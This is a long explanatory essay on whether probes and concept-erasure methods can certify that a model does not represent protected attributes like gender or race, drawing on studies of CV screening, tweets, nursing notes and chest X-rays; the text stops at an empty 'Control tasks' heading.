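# Using probes to certify that a model does not represent protected attributes

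## What would it mean to certify that a model does not represent an attribute?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the gender of a person described in a text, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Probes can often predict protected attributes, which are characteristics such as gender, race and age that the law or an organisation restricts as a basis for decisions. Since 2016 researchers have also developed methods, now usually called concept erasure, for removing such an attribute from a model's internal numbers. A developer could use these tools together to issue a kind of certificate. The developer would remove the attribute, show that probes no longer find it, and state that the model does not represent it, giving the evidence and its limits so that others can rely on the statement.

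Suppose a firm screens CVs with a language model that reads a CV and a job description and answers yes or no to an interview. The firm has deleted names and pronouns, and an engineer has trained a few probes for gender that did little better than guessing. The firm now wants to tell applicants that its model "does not represent gender". That claim could mean several things, and the engineer's result supports some of them much better than others.

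### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers for every token, using the previous layer's numbers for that token and for others. These numbers are the model's activations, and a representation is the vector of activations for one input at a given layer and position. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model that *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines for gender bias, has 28 layers and 3,072 numbers per token at each layer. A CV of 600 tokens therefore produces 16,800 vectors, and "the representation" of that CV is whichever vector, or average of vectors, the engineer chooses to save.

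To build a probe, the engineer gathers CVs whose authors' gender is known, runs them through the model without changing it, and saves one vector of activations per CV. The engineer then divides the vectors into a training set, used to fit the probe's weights, and a test set held out from training. Only the test score counts, because a classifier with 3,072 inputs can memorise a few thousand training examples. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and predicts "woman" if the sum passes a threshold. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also use nonlinear combinations of activations.

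A probe's test accuracy has to be compared with the accuracy it could reach by ignoring the vectors. If men wrote 70% of the CVs, a probe that always predicts "man" is 70% accurate, which is called the majority baseline. Leakage is the margin by which a probe still beats this baseline after an attempt to remove the attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reduces a probe's accuracy on gender to about 56% on a dataset in which 53.7% of the people are men, so the leakage is a little over two points. On a balanced dataset, the same accuracy would mean about six points of leakage.

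Accuracy can also miss information about an attribute when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose 90% of applicants are men, but the representation distinguishes a batch of CVs in which only 60% are. The best guess for every CV is still "man", so the probe's accuracy stays at 90%, even though an applicant in that batch has a 40% chance of being a woman, compared with 10% overall. Balancing the groups before testing avoids this problem.

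### Two datasets

Few public datasets combine real hiring or credit decisions with protected attributes, so most of the research relies on substitutes. Two of them recur.

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from a web archive by searching for lines that open with a name and a job title. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from professors (118,400 biographies) to rappers (1,406). A classifier predicts the occupation from the text after the opening sentence, and the gender label comes from the pronouns in the biography. The dataset suits erasure research because gender is correlated with occupation but does not determine it. For instance, women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set.

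DIAL consists of tweets from a corpus that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with 59.2 million geotagged messages that 2.8 million American users sent in 2013, looked up the racial make-up of the census area around each message (usually 600 to 3,000 people), and fitted a statistical model that links words to those demographics. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, turned the corpus into a benchmark. They kept tweets that the model assigned with over 80% confidence to African-American English or Standard American English, and used the two dialects as proxies for Black and white authors. Their two tasks, predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad and whether it mentions another user, have no inherent link to race. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the dialects, but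 the version of the sentiment task that Simai and colleagues use is 63% Standard American English. On that version, a race probe with 56% accuracy would do worse than always guessing Standard American English.

### Absent, unreadable, unused

An attribute z is *absent* from a representation h if the two are statistically independent, meaning that h has the same distribution for every value of z. For gender, this requires p(h | woman) = p(h | man) for every possible h. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the equivalent condition that the mutual information between h and z, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is exactly zero. No classifier can then predict z from h better than the baseline, and any decision computed from h alone will favour men and women at the same rate.

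The attribute is *unreadable* if no classifier in a stated family predicts z from h better than it could by ignoring h. Elazar and Goldberg called such an attribute "guarded", and later authors define guardedness with respect to a given family. The claim covers only the classifiers in that family, so a wider family makes it stronger.

The attribute is *unused* if the model's decisions do not depend on it. This is a claim about behaviour, so auditors can test it without examining the model's internals. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, for example, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name, and counted how often the answer changed.

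A probe can read an attribute that the model does not use. Suppose a model represents a CV as two numbers, years of experience and a code for gender, and recommends an interview whenever the first number is at least five. A probe can read gender without error, but no decision depends on it. *It's How You Ask* found something close to this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A linear probe identified the gender of the name at the end of a message with 71.7% accuracy, yet the names had no effect on the model's outputs. A probe that distinguished writing features associated with women from those associated with men reached 98.8%, and writing style did change the outputs. A firm that varied only the names would have missed this stronger signal and concluded that the model did not use gender.

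An attribute can also be fully present when a probe cannot read it. Suppose the representation is two numbers, each +1 or −1, that have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, with all four combinations equally common. Neither number alone predicts gender. A linear probe trained in the usual way, by logistic regression, gives both numbers a weight of zero and assigns everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. A probe that multiplies the two numbers is right every time. Some linear boundaries would classify three of the four combinations correctly, but logistic regression does not find them because it scores probabilities. Even "linear probe" is therefore an incomplete description of a test. Elazar and Goldberg found a similar problem in practice. They trained a network to hide race from a built-in classifier until that classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, but a new classifier with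 the same architecture then recovered race from the same data with 56% accuracy.

Companies do not always distinguish these claims when describing their products. Workday, a maker of recruiting software, faces a lawsuit alleging that its tools discriminate, which it denies. Workday's *Trust by Design* says the tools are "not designed to identify" race, age, disability or gender, and are not trained on them. This claim concerns intentions and training data, and it could be true even if the simplest probe could recover gender from the model's activations. Workday's *Demystifying AI in Hiring* says the tools do not "consider or use" protected characteristics. This is a claim of disuse, which an audit of decisions could test. Neither is a claim that the tools do not represent these attributes.

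Erasure research has moved from making an attribute unreadable to some probes towards making it absent. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction that tracked gender in word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language software assigned to words, and removed it by projection. Adversarial training, which Elazar and Goldberg tested, was meant to stop a network from encoding the attribute at all. In 2020 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues returned to projection, training a linear probe, removing the direction it used, and repeating until linear probes failed. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues replaced this loop with a single formula and proved that it prevents any linear probe from recovering the attribute. Nonlinear probes still could, so recent methods, including that of Simai and colleagues, aim for statistical independence between the representation and the attribute.

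### What a claim has to specify

Whichever claim the firm chooses, it has no definite content until the firm has settled six things.

- The model version must be exact. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured male applicants by 1.92 percentage points, while GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no detectable gap. Those are differences in decisions, but retraining changes representations too, and a probe result for one release is no evidence about the next.

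- For absence and unreadability, the layer and token position matter as much as the model. Simai and colleagues save the vector at a special summary token for one model, BERT, and the average over all tokens for three others. When they steer a model's text they edit the last layer, because after an edit further down, later layers partly undo it by drawing on positions that nobody edited. An attribute can be missing from the vector the engineer tested and still reach the decision by another route.

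- A result holds for a population of inputs. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), language models inferred gender from anonymised CVs with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.911 and 0.980 when the CVs contained social and cultural markers such as hobbies. Without the markers the score was about 0.47. The text around the CV counts as well. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a company's name, location and culture description to the prompt, and the racial gap in one model's interview rate went from 2% to 11%.

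- Someone has to say where the attribute labels came from, which is a large enough problem to need its own discussion below.

- The classifier family includes the size of the probes and how hard the tester tried. Simai and colleagues use networks with five hidden layers, train each three times and report the highest accuracy. Much earlier work used a single hidden layer, which they warn understates leakage.

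- Finally, there is the tolerance, the leakage the firm will accept. Zero is not a workable figure. With 1,000 test CVs, chance alone moves a measured accuracy by about three points either way. The task may also set a floor: *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that in Bias in Bios occupation by itself predicts gender with 62% accuracy, so a representation that keeps occupation perfectly cannot bring a good gender probe below that.

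### What the labels leave out

A probe can only test for an attribute as somebody has labelled it. De-Arteaga and colleagues labelled gender using the pronouns "he" and "she", and they acknowledge that a binary scheme erases people who do not fit it. Elazar and Goldberg also used two genders, arguing that many real decisions still depend on binary gender. That is a fair reason to use binary labels, but a certificate based on them provides no evidence about non-binary applicants. Karvonen and Marks likewise compare only Black with white and male with female candidates, and they list age, disability, pregnancy and other racial groups among what they did not examine.

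The race labels in DIAL are weaker still, because nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what their race was. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures behind the labels a rough proxy, and note that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African-American. The labels also depend on the words in the tweets, so they partly describe the language itself. A Black author who writes Standard American English counts as white in this benchmark. If a model inferred that author's race from a mention of a church or a neighbourhood, a probe trained on DIAL could miss it.

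Wrong labels also make leakage look smaller. If 10% of the labels in a balanced test are wrong at random, a probe that would beat guessing by five points with correct labels will appear to beat it by four. With a tolerance of four and a half points, the firm's model would pass only because of the label errors.

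## Is an attribute absent if the model was never given it?

Leaving a protected attribute out of a model's input does not make the attribute absent from the model, because the rest of the input usually still carries it, and training a network for some other task does nothing to remove it. Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for omitting the attribute and expecting that the model then cannot use it. The firm in the CV example followed this policy when it deleted names and pronouns before its model processed the CVs, but the deletion would not support an argument that the model cannot represent gender.

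A proxy is a feature that carries information about an attribute without naming it. A single proxy may be nearly useless for predicting the attribute. Suppose a certain hobby appears on 55% of women's CVs and 45% of men's. In a balanced pool, someone who guesses gender from that hobby alone will be right 55% of the time. If there are more such features, each independent of the others within each gender, a majority vote over 25 of them is right about 69% of the time, and over 100 about 84%. Accuracy still builds up this way after the most informative features are deleted, but more slowly.

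### Survey answers and nursing notes

In *SOMnibus* and, at greater length, in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026), Bingham, Arussy and Aran tested whether withheld attributes could be recovered from weak proxies. They used answers to 22 questions on ethics and morals from the World Values Survey in five countries, withholding the respondents' ages. They also used 27,024 records from a US census dataset, withholding age, income and capital gains and removing every column whose correlation with the withheld attribute exceeded 0.3. They then fitted a self-organising map, which is a grid of prototype records that training pulls towards the real records most like them. They measured each person's distance to the nearest prototype and compared those distances with the withheld attribute using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

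The correlation with age was 0.85 in Canada, 0.52 in the United States and 0.83 in the census data, and the correlation with income was 0.69. Five standard ways of compressing data reached at most 0.44. The 0.85 needs replication because Bingham and colleagues did not train an ordinary nonlinear predictor of age on the same answers, which would show whether so high a figure is plausible. Their Canadian map also has about 195,000 prototypes for 4,018 people, so it is hard to say what the distance to the nearest prototype measures. But even a correlation of 0.44 would disprove a claim that withholding age had removed it.

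Free text contains more proxies than a questionnaire does. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) used nurses' notes on 28,032 patients in Boston and 29,807 in New York, all of whom had reported their race as Black or white. They deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" and, from the New York notes, neighbourhoods and area codes that pointed to race. They then measured how well classifiers could predict race using AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen white patient. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the size of each group. Classifiers that used only counts of the remaining words reached 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When the team also deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC fell only to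 0.73.

Some of the predictive words were medical, such as "sickle" and "hypertension", and some were religious, such as "baptist" and "kosher". Others reflected how nurses wrote. "Reddened" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was white, although there is no clinical reason for Black patients to have these symptoms less often. Someone listing racial terms to redact would be unlikely to include "reddened".

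Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten of the redacted notes, and the physicians were right 54% of the time. The team had chosen four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model also did no better than guessing on these ten. Comparing the physicians' score with the model's overall accuracy would therefore overstate the model's advantage. Still, the physicians called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses, which suggests that a human reviewer cannot tell by reading a redacted text whether it still reveals the patient's race.

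*Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from the values of their vital signs alone.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from medical images. On three collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was 0.98 or 0.99, and it stayed above 0.95 when they tested a network on a collection from a different hospital system. The networks also predicted race from other images, with an AUC of 0.96 for chest CT scans, 0.91 for X-rays of the neck, 0.87 for X-rays of the hand and 0.81 for mammograms.

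The team then degraded the images to find out what in them carried information about race. They filtered out everything except fine texture, until the team's radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, and networks trained on those pictures still recognised race. Networks trained on images of 160 by 160 pixels kept an AUC above 0.95, and even images of 4 by 4 pixels gave results better than chance. Adding noise to the test images lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. When the team divided each image into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. A developer therefore could not remove race from these images by deleting a particular part.

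### What training for another task preserves

If a network can learn to predict race from images, the images contain information about race. A certificate would usually concern a model trained for something else, such as finding disease. Such a model cannot hold more information about race than its input does, but its training rewards predicting disease and does not penalise keeping information about race. A typical network for X-rays represents each image as 1,024 numbers. Those numbers are very unlikely to be independent of race unless the model was trained to make them so.

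In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its representations, which amounts to a linear probe. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for white patients. They concluded that disease detectors are likely to learn racial cues and to use them in their decisions.

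Glocker, Jones and colleagues disputed the inference in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021). They ran the same test on four networks, using 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 patients. The first network had learned to detect disease from all the patients in the training set, and the second from the white patients only. The third had learned to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the fourth was untrained, with random weights. The AUCs for race were as follows.

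| Training of the frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe read race from the network trained on photographs as well as from the disease detectors, although that network had never been trained on X-rays and so cannot have learned to recognise race in them. A successful probe therefore does not show that a model learned to recognise race, still less that its diagnoses depend on race. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test that catches every true case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. They also trained a network to predict race and sex alongside disease. It recognised race far better than the probes did, but detected disease about as accurately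 as the ordinary disease detector. They found no strong evidence that the ordinary detector used race, though its scores for fluid around the lungs were somewhat shifted for Black patients. However, RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes a larger pretrained model whose disease-related features differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients.

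The table is evidence against a claim that race is absent, whether or not the models use it. Networks retain information about race by default, and even networks with random weights preserve much of it.

Newer models follow the same pattern. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained linear probes on representations of chest X-rays from three frozen networks. Probes on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, achieved an AUC of 0.98 for sex and 0.76 for race. Those on BiomedCLIP, a model trained on scientific images and their captions, achieved 0.89 and 0.68. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) examined six models trained to match medical images with text. A small neural network predicted sex from the representations of all six with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.97, and race with AUCs between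 0.67 and 0.80. Yet two-dimensional plots of the representations showed no clear grouping by sex, race or age, so a developer relying on them could have declared the attributes absent.

Language models also pick up traits that nobody states. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found this with hobbies on CVs, and *It's How You Ask* found it with writing style. A model could therefore pick up a user's gender from their writing style even if they never mention it.

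### Physical signal, confounder or proxy

Researchers disagree about why these predictions succeed. The input may carry a direct physical signal, such as vocal pitch that reflects the speaker's sex. It may carry a confounder, a factor that happens to differ between the groups in a particular dataset, such as age or the type of scanner. Or it may carry a social proxy, such as a name, a place of worship or a nurse's choice of words.

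Gichoya and colleagues tested possible confounders by trying to predict race from them without the image. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, far below the image networks. Race also remained predictable when all the images came from one hospital location or one type of machine. They concluded that none of these confounders explained the result. However, hospital records describe a patient's body and illnesses much more crudely than an image does, which weakens the test. When they trained a network on data in which disease was equally common in every racial group, its AUC fell to 0.75, which suggests that differences in disease rates may have contributed to the result. Some of the drop may instead reflect a smaller training set, because balancing a dataset usually means discarding images.

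*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) manipulated the confounders instead of measuring them, using heart ultrasound videos from two hospital systems. Networks predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.85 at a hospital they had not trained on, but race only weakly, at 0.63 to 0.71. The team then built training sets that linked race to sex or age to varying degrees, up to one where every white patient was male and every other patient female. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on the imbalance, while changing the racial mix barely affected the prediction of sex or age. When race and sex are completely linked in training, a network that "predicts race" is predicting sex. It can score well only if the test patients have the same imbalance, so its score depends on the test population as well as the model.

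The heart study makes a good case that confounders explain much of the race signal in ultrasound. It is still unclear whether the same is true of X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier findings that recording settings, such as the view, contribute strongly to the signal. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that a higher collarbone in the image went with a lower score for Black race. An expert panel suspected bedside X-rays, which show the collarbone higher, but that explanation predicted the opposite effect.

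None of these explanations would make a claim of absence true. If age predicts race among a hospital's patients and the representation contains age, then race and the representation are not independent in that hospital, regardless of the biology. The explanation does affect whether a test result holds at other hospitals. Leakage from a confounder can shrink or grow with the mix of patients, so a figure measured at one hospital may be wrong at another.

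### Where a claim of absence starts

An attribute that the input carries is therefore unlikely to be absent from the model's representations, and this low prior probability limits how confident of absence an auditor can be after a probe fails. Suppose an auditor gives a 5% chance that the representations of the firm's redacted CVs are free of gender. Suppose also that the auditor's probes find gender in 70% of the representations that contain it and never report it where it is absent. If the probes find nothing, the probability of absence rises to about 15%. The same result would have raised it to about 77% if the auditor had started at 50%.

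The firm can get a rough idea of whether the redacted CVs still reveal gender by training the strongest classifier it can on them. If that classifier predicts gender, then gender can be absent from the representation only if something between the input and the probed layer removed it, and the firm should be able to say what did. If the classifier fails, the result is weaker evidence, because a better one might succeed.

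For some models, absence is the wrong goal. Duffy and colleagues point out that hearts differ between men and women and change with age, and clinicians have separate reference values for different ages. A model with no information about sex or age would have to judge every heart by one standard. In the nursing notes, "sickle" predicts race because sickle cell anaemia is more common in Black patients, so a system that removed every trace of race would have to remove part of the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues add that a model may sometimes need group characteristics to treat groups fairly. For a hospital in this position, a claim about how its model uses sex or race is more useful than a claim that the model does not represent them.

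## What does it show when a probe finds nothing?

When a probe finds nothing, it shows that one kind of classifier, trained in one way on one sample of representations, could not predict the attribute. This is evidence that classifiers of that kind cannot predict it. It is much weaker evidence that the attribute is absent, because a different classifier, a larger sample or another layer might have revealed it.

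### Information that a classifier can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) defined V-information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It measures how much a given family of classifiers, V, can learn about one variable from another.

The measure depends on the probability that a probe assigns to each person's true gender. The probe's loss for that person is minus the logarithm (base 2) of this probability, in bits. A probe that gives the true gender a 50% chance loses 1 bit, one that gives it 90% loses 0.15 bits, and one that gives it 10% loses 3.3 bits. The average loss over everyone is the cross-entropy. Let H_V(z) be the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in V can reach while ignoring the representation h, and H_V(z | h) the lowest it can reach using h. The V-information is the difference:

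I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

In the Bias in Bios dataset, where 53.7% of the people are men, H_V(z) is 0.996 bits. If the best linear probe lowers the cross-entropy to 0.986 bits, the V-information for linear probes is 0.01 bits. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) use V-information to define a representation as guarded against V, with tolerance ε, if I_V(h → z) < ε.

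If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, which is zero only when the attribute is absent. For a narrower family, V-information can be zero even when mutual information is large. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the original text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a classifier that can only process ordinary language has almost no usable information about the topic until the message is decrypted. Computation on h can therefore increase its V-information about z, although it cannot increase their mutual information. A later layer of a model could thus make an attribute readable to a probe that could not read it at an earlier layer.

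Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far V-information measured on a sample can be from the true value. The bound has one term that grows with the flexibility of V and another that shrinks with sample size. For 2,400 people, and classifiers that always give a person's true gender at least a 37% chance, the second term alone is 0.16 bits at 95% confidence. This is a worst case, but it is large compared with the 1 bit gained from knowing a balanced binary attribute completely. The bound also assumes that the probe is the best classifier in V on the sample. Logistic regression finds the best linear probe, but training a neural network isn't guaranteed to find the best network, so a network's failure is evidence only about what that training run could find.

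### Four clusters

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes something very nonlinearly can have high mutual information but little usable information about it. The earlier example of two numbers whose signs agree for women and differ for men is an extreme case. Suppose the numbers now vary and the CVs form four equal clusters, with women's around (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and men's around (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The average for each gender is (0, 0).

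A linear probe gives each CV a score, a·h₁ + b·h₂ + c, and converts the score into a probability. Because the two averages are the same, the mean score is c for both women and men, whatever a and b are. Spreading the scores around c only increases the cross-entropy, because a confident mistake adds more to it than an equally confident correct answer removes. As in the earlier example, the best linear probe therefore gives everyone a 50% chance of being a woman, so the V-information is exactly zero.

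A neural network with four hidden units can compute |h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|. This is positive when h₁ and h₂ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. For example, it is 4 at (2, 2) and −4 at (2, −2). The network classifies every CV correctly, and its V-information is the full 1 bit.

Accuracy and cross-entropy can disagree about the same probe, so an auditor who reports only one can miss leakage that the other would show. The linear rule "woman if h₁ + h₂ is more than 2" is 75% accurate, although no linear probe has any cross-entropy gain. The rule misclassifies the women around (−2, −2), who are furthest on the wrong side of the boundary and so add the most to the cross-entropy. An auditor who used only the rule's yes-or-no answers, and noted how often each was right, would gain 0.31 bits of information about gender. Overconfidence can also make the two measures disagree. A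 probe that is right 80% of the time on balanced groups but always gives 97% confidence has a cross-entropy of 1.05 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from guessing.

### Other layers and other groups

In the four-cluster example, h₁ and h₂ are each independent of gender, since h₁ is positive for half of the women and half of the men. Suppose the model stores h₁ at one token and h₂ at another. An auditor who tests each position separately could then prove that gender is absent at every one, but the next layer could still recover it by combining the two.

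In practice, researchers test far fewer positions than that. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) evaluate concept erasure on thirteen language models and probe only the middle layer of each. If a probe finds nothing at one layer and token of the firm's CV-screening model, that result covers one of the 16,800 vectors the model produces for a 600-token CV.

Testing more places makes false alarms more likely. If the firm probes all 28 layers and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%. One remedy is to repeat the whole search many times with shuffled gender labels and compare the highest real score with the highest score from each shuffled run.

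A probe can also find nothing across a whole population even when separate probes succeed within each subgroup. Suppose h₁ is positive for senior applicants and negative for junior ones. Among senior applicants, h₂ is positive for women and negative for men, so a linear probe predicts gender perfectly. Among junior applicants, the signs of h₂ are reversed, so another linear probe is also perfect, but one trained on both groups together finds nothing.

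The firm would therefore have to train a separate probe for each subgroup it cares about, rather than just break down the overall probe's scores by subgroup. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) makes the related point that an average over a subgroup is not strictly V-information, because the classifier learned from a different distribution.

### What 2,400 test cases can show

Avitan and colleagues use 12,000 texts for each combination of language model and attribute, and hold out 2,400 of them for testing. With that many test cases, an accuracy measured at the majority baseline of 53.7% has a 95% interval of about two points either way, so a probe that scores exactly at baseline could have a true accuracy of 55.7%.

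Accuracy is an average over everyone, so even two points of leakage can mean that a probe identifies some people's gender with certainty. Suppose it does this for a fraction q of people and guesses "man" for everyone else. Its accuracy is then 0.537 + 0.463q, and two points of leakage correspond to a q of 4.3%. If the firm has 10,000 applicants, that is about 430 people, perhaps because their CVs mention a women's college or a fraternity. A very slight signal about everybody could produce the same average accuracy.

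Narrowing the confidence interval to half a percentage point either way would take about 38,000 test cases. Yet Avitan and colleagues count a model as "at chance" when the probe's accuracy is within half a point of the baseline. Their erasure method produces a series of edited representations. From those that do limited damage to other information, they report the one whose leakage is closest to zero. They choose and score it on the same test texts, which favours versions whose measured leakage is near zero by luck. They acknowledge that their leakage figures are measurements under a fixed protocol and do not guarantee that the attribute is unrecoverable.

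The uncertainty is larger for subgroups. If 5% of the 2,400 test cases are people over 60, there are 120 of them, and the interval on the probe's accuracy for that group is about nine points either way.

Simai and colleagues show that a test can miss race information in a model's representations because the sample is too small. After trying to erase race from representations of the DIAL tweets, they measured the statistical dependence between the representations and the race labels. They then shuffled the labels 500 times to see how much dependence would appear by chance, and repeated the test on 20 separate samples. With 1,000 tweets per sample, none of the 20 tests detected dependence. With 2,000, four did. With 5,000, 13 did on the mention task and 10 on the sentiment task, when chance alone would produce about one.

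### An adversary at chance

Elazar and Goldberg gave the best-known warning against trusting a failed classifier. In 2018 adversarial training was a popular way to remove an attribute. An encoder turns a tweet into a vector, and a classifier uses the vector for the main task, such as predicting sentiment. A second classifier, the adversary, is trained to predict race from the same vector, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction harder. When the adversary's accuracy falls to 50% on balanced data, the encoder appears to have removed race.

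Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same architecture and data as the adversary. They ran this test for race on DIAL, and for gender and age on tweets by 436 users whose details annotators took largely from LinkedIn. The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in every case. The attacker's accuracy is listed below, along with its accuracy on an encoder trained without an adversary and the accuracy of a network trained directly to predict the attribute.

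| Main task | Attribute | Trained directly | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information but left much of it. For gender, the attacker's accuracy fell by less than two points. The test sets had about 10,000 tweets, so chance would explain only about one point of leakage.

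The encoder had not fully hidden race even in the tweets it trained on, so overfitting does not explain the remaining leakage. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the rest still reached 58% to 64% accuracy. The attacker recovered race with 59.7% accuracy on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, compared with 56.0% on the original test set. A developer who tests only on data from the erasure procedure may therefore underestimate leakage for new users.

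V-information suggests why the adversary's score was misleading. Guardedness depends on the best classifier in the family, but the adversary is a single classifier trained against an encoder that is constantly updated to make it fail. The adversary can score at chance because it has not adapted to the encoder's latest changes. Once the encoder is fixed, a new classifier can be trained long enough to recover whatever information about the attribute remains.

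Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, giving it more weight in training, and using several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the leakage of race on the sentiment task from 6.0 points to 4.8, but with ten the model could not learn the main task. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, larger adversaries increased the leakage. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely.

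Tweets that the attackers consistently labeled correctly for race contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed. Rare words seldom appear in training, so the encoder has few chances to learn to hide them. For the firm, this suggests that unusual CVs may be the ones that still reveal an attribute when the average score suggests it is hidden.

Elazar and Goldberg advised ignoring the adversary's score and testing with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data. Later work on erasure has largely adopted the separate attacker. Avitan and colleagues train a new neural network on the edited representations, citing Elazar and Goldberg for the procedure, and Simai and colleagues also train new probes after erasure. Studies still differ in how strong their new probes are.

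### How strong should a probe be?

A larger network is not always a stronger test. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes representations from which neural networks predicted the protected attribute no better than chance, while a support vector machine that classifies vectors by their distance from selected training examples reached about 80% accuracy. The researchers then reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, which also reached about 80%. The information had been present from the start, but the networks had missed it because they were hard to train.

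*Refit the Probe* (2026) contains a milder example from small models trained on artificial tasks. In one comparison, a linear probe scored 0.560 and a neural network probe only 0.525. A network of that kind can closely approximate any linear probe, so its lower score must come from how it was trained.

Akbari and colleagues therefore run three neural networks and seven versions of a support vector machine, and report the highest accuracy among the ten. Simai and colleagues use three other kinds of classifier alongside their main probe. One is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each vector the most common label among the training vectors closest to it. The accuracies after erasure were as follows:

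| Classifier | Gender, Bias in Bios | Race, DIAL mention | Race, DIAL sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The classifiers' results differ most on the mention task. The neural network detects 2.8 points of leakage, which would be equivalent to fully recovering the attribute for about 6% of people, and the nearest-neighbour classifier detects 7.2, equivalent to about 14%. No single classifier detects the most leakage in all three columns, so a certificate based on one classifier would depend on which one the tester chose.

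Akbari and colleagues also propose checking whether a flexible classifier can memorise the labels of its training examples. In their tests, a network with five hidden layers eventually could not, and they take this as evidence that the two groups' representations overlap. This is better evidence than a low test score alone, but a network can also fail to memorise its examples because it is hard to train, as they had just found.

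A tester can measure a probe's sensitivity by planting a signal. The firm could add a weak gender code to its erased representations, such as the four-cluster pattern in two of the dimensions, and see whether its probes find it. If the probes miss the planted code, their failure to find one in the real representations means little. Repeating the test with signals of different kinds and strengths would also give an auditor some basis for estimating the detection rate, which is needed to turn a null result into a probability that the code is absent.

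### Control tasks

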